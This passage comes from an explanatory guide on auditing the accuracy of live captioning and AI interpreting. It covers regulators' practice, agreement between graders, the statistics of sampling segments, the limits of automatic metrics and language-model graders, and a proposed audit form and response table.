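The delay was less satisfactory, averaging 5.6 seconds in the final report compared with the three Ofcom recommended (The Limping Chicken, *Ofcom publishes fourth report into live subtitles, saying delay is too long*, 2015). Most samples also had moments when the subtitles probably went by too fast for viewers to follow, often because broadcasters had sped up prepared subtitles to reduce the delay. If Ofcom had measured only delay, these faster subtitles would have looked like an improvement. An audit of AI interpreting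 should therefore measure delay and speaking speed as well as accuracy.

Ofcom also looked for causes outside the subtitlers' control. It asked broadcasters to list recorded programmes that arrived so late they had to be subtitled live. *Negotiating quality assessment in media accessibility* reports that producers began delivering material earlier, and that subtitles became more accurate and less delayed over the two years. There was no comparison group, so better technology may explain some of the improvement. The health department could look for a similar cause, such as a script that reached its translator too late.

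The published scores were also easy to misread, because 96% sounds excellent to most people but the reviewers considered subtitles with that score virtually unreadable. They converted the scores to a ten-point scale, on which the national average of 98.4% became a 6. News reports still focused on the number and ignored the written assessments.

A later audit shows what a reader can miss by relying on a single number. In 2020 the American captioning company Vitac commissioned a comparison of stenographers, who type on shorthand keyboards, with respeakers and automatic captions. Romero-Fresco and Fresno analysed an hour of captions per method, made by captioning three ten-minute clips twice. The last column below gives their error totals multiplied by the share they graded as "serious", NER's term for critical errors.

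| Captions | Accuracy rate | Errors in the hour | Share serious | Serious errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stenographers | 99.1% | 307 | 4% | About 12 |
| Respeakers | 98.6% | 438 | 3% | About 13 |
| Automatic | 96.3% | 1,295 | 1% | About 13 |

The automatic captions had four times as many errors as the stenographers' captions but roughly the same number of plausible falsehoods. The percentages are rounded, so the figure for the automatic captions could be anywhere from 7 to 19. The automatic captions were still much harder to follow.

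### How far graders agree

The 30 evaluators in the British review gave the same material accuracy rates that differed by an average of 0.09 percentage points, which is close agreement for a subjective task. But in the 7,800-word briefing, that difference equals seven points, the deduction for seven critical errors or 28 minor ones. Two careful evaluators could therefore report almost the same accuracy rate but disagree about whether the audience heard seven dangerous falsehoods.

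Two graders can also give the same score without finding the same errors. Korybski and colleagues compared two trained evaluators' lists of errors in 100 interpreted sentences. One evaluator's list contained 90% of the errors on the other's, and 18% of its entries were missing from the other's. The two evaluators then met an experienced conference interpreter to settle their differences.

Some disagreements between evaluators come from different ideas of what the output is for. *The use of artificial intelligence in the assessment of live subtitling quality* (Romero-Fresco, Alonso Amigo and Alonso Bacigalupe, 2024) describes evaluators who treated captions as a record of speech and accepted a missing comma after "however". Others treated captions as written text and marked an error, partly because some deaf viewers read them in their second or third language. The captioning company AI-Media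 eventually asked for a common set of rules.

Graders might also favour their own employer. Canada tested this in 2017 and 2018, when 11 evaluators scored live captions and two of them assessed each programme separately. Evaluators who worked for a broadcaster did not rate its programmes more favourably than outsiders did. However, they knew that someone else would score the same programme, a check that is missing when a vendor audits itself without a second grader.

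The health department should have two reviewers grade some of the same segments before discussing them, and keep both sets of grades. If only one reviewer considers an error critical, the department should treat it as critical until they settle the matter, because a correction becomes less useful with every hour.

### What regulators check now

Canada has gone furthest in making caption audits routine. Broadcasters there used to have to reach 95% word-for-word accuracy in live English captions, but they complained that the test penalised sensible editing and that none of them could pass it. Live English programming now has to score 98 on a Canadian version of NER, according to the captioning vendor ENCO. The public broadcaster TVO measured two programmes a month from December 2024 to November 2025 and reported an average of 99.35%.

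According to the CRTC's *ASL* call for comments on reporting and compliance, the regulator can ask for extra monthly measurements if it learns of a problem, and it may add further requirements if a broadcaster repeatedly fails to comply. Broadcasters must also file reports on their efforts to improve, which the regulator publishes.

CRTC (2026) requires streaming services to caption all their new original programmes, including live ones, within a year. Mondaq's *The CRTC Releases Three New Policy Decisions* gives the deadline as 25 May 2027. Captions on live streamed programmes do not have a fixed accuracy standard yet, so the regulator will monitor their quality instead.

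The United States and Australia chose to rely on complaints about live captions. In 2014 the American regulator rejected numerical standards and said it would count on viewers to report poor captions. *Negotiating quality assessment in media accessibility* argues that relying on complaints amounts to no real assessment. The criticism applies even more strongly to AI interpreting, since listeners rarely notice an error when the interpretation sounds fluent.

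### How many segments to grade

Suppose a reviewer draws 60 of the briefing's 312 segments at random and finds nothing seriously wrong. The other 252 could still contain errors. If the briefing has *b* bad segments, the chance that the sample misses them all is:

chance of a clean sample = C(312 − b, 60) ÷ C(312, 60)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k segments from n. The chance that a sample of 60 is clean is 5.9% if 13 segments in the briefing are bad and 4.7% if 14 are. Chances below 5% are conventionally treated as implausible, so after a clean sample, up to 13 segments, about 4% of the briefing, could plausibly be bad.

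| Segments graded, all good | Bad segments still plausible |
|---|---|
| 30 | 28 |
| 60 | 13 |
| 100 | 7 |
| 200 | 2 |
| 312 | 0 |

For a first briefing, or one on a dangerous subject, the department should grade all 312 segments. Sampling makes more sense once briefings are regular. If the department sampled 60 segments from each of ten briefings and found no bad ones, the ten briefings could still plausibly contain up to 14 bad segments in total, an average of between one and two per briefing. If the vendor changes the model halfway through, the earlier samples provide little evidence about the new one.

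When a random sample from a large number of recordings contains no critical errors, the upper limit on the share of recordings with such errors is roughly three divided by the sample size. If a clinic reviews 300 randomly chosen calls out of several thousand and finds no critical errors, such errors probably affect fewer than 1% of calls. The clinic should sample whole calls, since several errors in one call may have the same cause.

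Random sampling is inefficient for finding errors that need correcting. The briefing in the earlier example had ten seriously wrong segments. Five were among the 40 segments about medication, dosage, negation or time. The automatic detector flagged 38 segments, eight of them correctly. The table shows how many of the ten errors a reviewer could expect to find by grading 60 segments chosen in different ways.

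| How the reviewer chooses 60 segments | Errors found, on average |
|---|---|
| At random | 1.9 |
| The 40 high-risk segments, plus 20 others at random | 5.4 |
| The 38 flagged segments, plus 22 others at random | 8.2 |

Auditors can't predict what they will find in recordings chosen because of complaints. The only faults in them may be spoken punctuation and long silences, because those are what listeners notice. The department should still investigate every complaint, especially complaints from people who know both languages.

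Targeted samples find more errors but overstate the overall error rate. Of the 38 flagged segments, 21% were seriously wrong. An auditor who applied that rate to all 312 segments would report about 66 errors when there were ten. A targeted sample also can't reveal errors the detector misses.

The department should therefore grade all 38 flagged segments and a random 60 of the other 274. If it finds eight errors in the flagged segments and one in the random sample, the estimate for the briefing is 8 + (1 ÷ 60 × 274), or about 13 errors. More often than not, the random sample will contain neither of the two errors that the detector missed. If the sample contains no errors, up to 11 missed errors would still be plausible, so the department has to combine random samples from several briefings before it can judge the detector.

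Someone other than the vendor should draw the random sample of segments, and only after the session, so that nobody can take extra care over them. The reviewer should also hear a sentence or two before and after each segment. Without that context, a reviewer could easily approve captions that wrongly implied an American recession was British.

### What automatic graders catch

Software could screen all 312 segments in minutes, but the simulated trials at Surrey show that the translation metric COMET can miss the errors that matter most. COMET's average score for consecutive interpreting into Romanian was 69. It gave these scores to a few courtroom lines, whose Romanian versions Braun and Singureanu translated back into English.

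| English | Meaning of the Romanian output | COMET score |
|---|---|---|
| "Thank you. You may read it." | Thank you. Maybe you read it. | 92 |
| "What did the officer say or do when you woke up?" | When did you wake up? | 76 |
| "Can you tell the court whether you have children?" | Children | 40 |
| "Where had you been earlier that day?" | No output | 36 |
| "What did you do before picking up the clothes?" | A kind of re-copying of "hini" | 28 |

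A screen that flagged everything below 60 would catch the last three. It would miss the first two, in which a permission turned into a guess and a question about the police disappeared. People in the courtroom are least likely to notice those two errors, so the screen would mostly catch errors that listeners could report themselves.

Simply counting wrong words exaggerates the problem. In Romero-Fresco and Fresno's slides, *The quality of automatic and human live captions in English*, three speech recognisers got 16% to 26% of the words wrong in an English interview. Their NER scores were still between 97% and 99.9%, because most of the errors did not affect the meaning.

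Language models can compare meanings and explain their grades, but they have been erratic. Korybski and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o transcripts of five-minute English speeches interpreted into Polish and asked it to find omissions. When it was given fresh instructions and one speech at a time, its lists agreed well with the human evaluators' (F1 scores of 0.72 to 0.90 out of 1). It also found some errors the evaluators had missed.

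The results got much worse when the researchers tried to save time. Given a file of 40 speeches, the model put comments in random places and deleted whole pages. When they asked it to repeat the task in the same conversation, it found on average 35% to 48% of the errors that people had marked, depending on the speech, and sometimes under 10%. A customised version with written instructions and graded examples did even worse, with overlaps as low as 2%. It skipped sentences, shortened others, and invented one about volunteering.

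The model misjudged one error that would worry a health department. An interpreter had replaced a specific statement about type 2 diabetes with a vague one about a "risk group". The model rated the error "no severity" and wrote that the interpretation stated the health risk correctly.

Training on graded examples helped with a simpler task, scoring captions in the same language as the speech. Romero-Fresco and colleagues built a tool called NER Buddy on OpenAI's models. An early version scored some Spanish captions 6.3 points lower than human evaluators did and marked three times as many errors. After the developers trained it on 900 human-graded errors, its scores differed from the human scores by 0.05 to 0.25 points.

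Those are differences between total scores, so the tool and the people could still have marked different errors. NER Buddy also had trouble with context. When a teacher at a whiteboard said she was "not a good drawer" and the captions showed "draw", it rated the error as serious, although any viewer could see what she meant.

The models kept confusing NER's "standard" and "serious" errors until the developers renamed them "nonsensical information" and "misleading information". An operator who asks a model to find critical errors should likewise describe what a critical error does to the audience.

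Current models are far more capable than GPT-4o and the models behind NER Buddy, and may well avoid the skipped sentences and invented text. The department can test this by planting a few dozen known errors in old recordings, including wrong doses and dropped negations, and counting how many the model detects. It should repeat the test whenever the model changes.

### Machines screen everything, people decide

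Braun and Singureanu recommend combining automatic screening with human grading. For the health briefing, the work could go as follows.

1. Software checks that the recording is complete and pairs each stretch of the official's speech with the output. A second recogniser makes a new transcript of the official's audio, because the live transcript may contain the error that the audit is looking for.
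2. The figure, name and negation checks run again on all 312 segments, with no time limit.
3. A language model compares each pair in a separate conversation, with the full instructions each time and the neighbouring sentences for context. Ordinary software keeps the count and confirms that the model has returned 312 answers and left the texts unchanged.
4. On the same day, a bilingual reviewer listens to every suspected critical error, every segment where the supervisor intervened and every segment that someone complained about.
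5. Within a week, the reviewer grades a random 60 of the remaining segments. A second reviewer grades 20 of them independently, as well as every error that the first reviewer called critical.

The third step uses separate conversations because of Korybski and colleagues' results. This takes more computing than one long conversation, but a single briefing has only 312 pairs.

If the software flags 38 segments, the first reviewer has 98 to grade, plus any from interventions and complaints. At two minutes each, the 98 take about three and a quarter hours, compared with almost ten and a half for the whole briefing. The reviewer should grade the random segments without seeing the model's rating, since a confident "no error" could easily influence the grade.

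If no reviewer knows both languages, the department may have to use a third language for the review. WHO did this for some speeches, using an English translation of the original. A mistake in that translation could make correct output look wrong or hide a real error, so a qualified translator should check any critical finding based on it.

### The audit form

Auditors need only the type and grade of each error to calculate an accuracy rate. The form also has to record what caused the error, whether anyone was warned and what happened afterwards. This form is a proposal, filled in with two invented cases.

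| Field | Health briefing | Clinic's phone line |
|---|---|---|
| What the source said | The child's dose is five millilitres | Patients may drink water before the test |
| What the audience heard | Fifteen millilitres | Water or black coffee |
| Type | Substitution | Addition |
| Severity | Critical | Critical |
| Cause | The recogniser heard "fifteen" | The agent added a claim that isn't in the leaflet |
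| Signalled? | No; the confidence score was 0.78 and the threshold 0.75 | No |
| Repaired? | Yes, aloud, after 40 seconds | No |
| Possible consequence | A parent gives three times the dose | The patient may have to repeat the test |
| Known consequence | None reported | One patient drank coffee before the test |
| Action | Message the listeners who left before the correction | Ring patients whose tests are still to come |

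The reviewer should enter a cause only if the records support it. In the first case, the live transcript is enough to identify the cause. A single speech-to-speech model may leave no such evidence, and the reviewer should then enter "unknown". A guess could lead the department to buy a better microphone when the fault was in the translation.

The possible and known consequences need separate lines because harm often goes unreported. "None reported" in the briefing's column means only that no parent has contacted the department, so it shouldn't lower the grade.

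Reviewers also need to fill in a shorter form for false alarms, such as a good sentence that the software flagged or the supervisor muted. If the department records only missed errors, every audit will look like a reason to make the software more sensitive, and the supervisor will end up with more alarms than she can check.

### What the findings should change

The department should agree on how it will respond to audit results before the first audit, while nobody has a bad result to explain away. The limits below are proposals.

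| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| A critical error that someone could still act on | Issue a correction at once, even if it is the only error |
| Several critical errors with confidence scores just above the threshold | Test a higher threshold on old recordings |
| Fewer than one alarm in ten is correct | Test a lower threshold, or limit alarms to doses, ages and dates |
| The same kind of critical error at two briefings in a row | Suspend AI for that content in that language |
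| An error that could have killed someone and that every live check missed | Suspend AI for that content in every language |
| Missing audio or logs | Don't use the system again until the recording works |

Whether to issue a correction depends on the harm the error could still do, so that decision shouldn't wait for the rest of the audit. Changing a threshold requires more evidence than one error. In the example on the form, a threshold of 0.80 would have flagged the wrong dose, but that error doesn't show how many good segments the threshold would also have flagged. Replaying ten old briefings at 0.80 would show whether the supervisor could handle the extra alarms.

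A suspension should be as narrow as the evidence allows. NHK, by contrast, shut down its subtitles in nine languages after a problem with one name in Chinese. If the health department's system keeps mistranslating dates into Romanian, a human interpreter could take over the Romanian answers about dates while the AI continues with the welcoming remarks. The person who approved the use of AI should decide on the suspension, and the vendor should have no vote.

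Before that person lifts it, the department should replay the faulty segments through the repaired system, along with new sentences that could trigger the same fault. A vendor can correct "the fifteenth of March" by adding one glossary entry, but the system may still get the sixteenth wrong.
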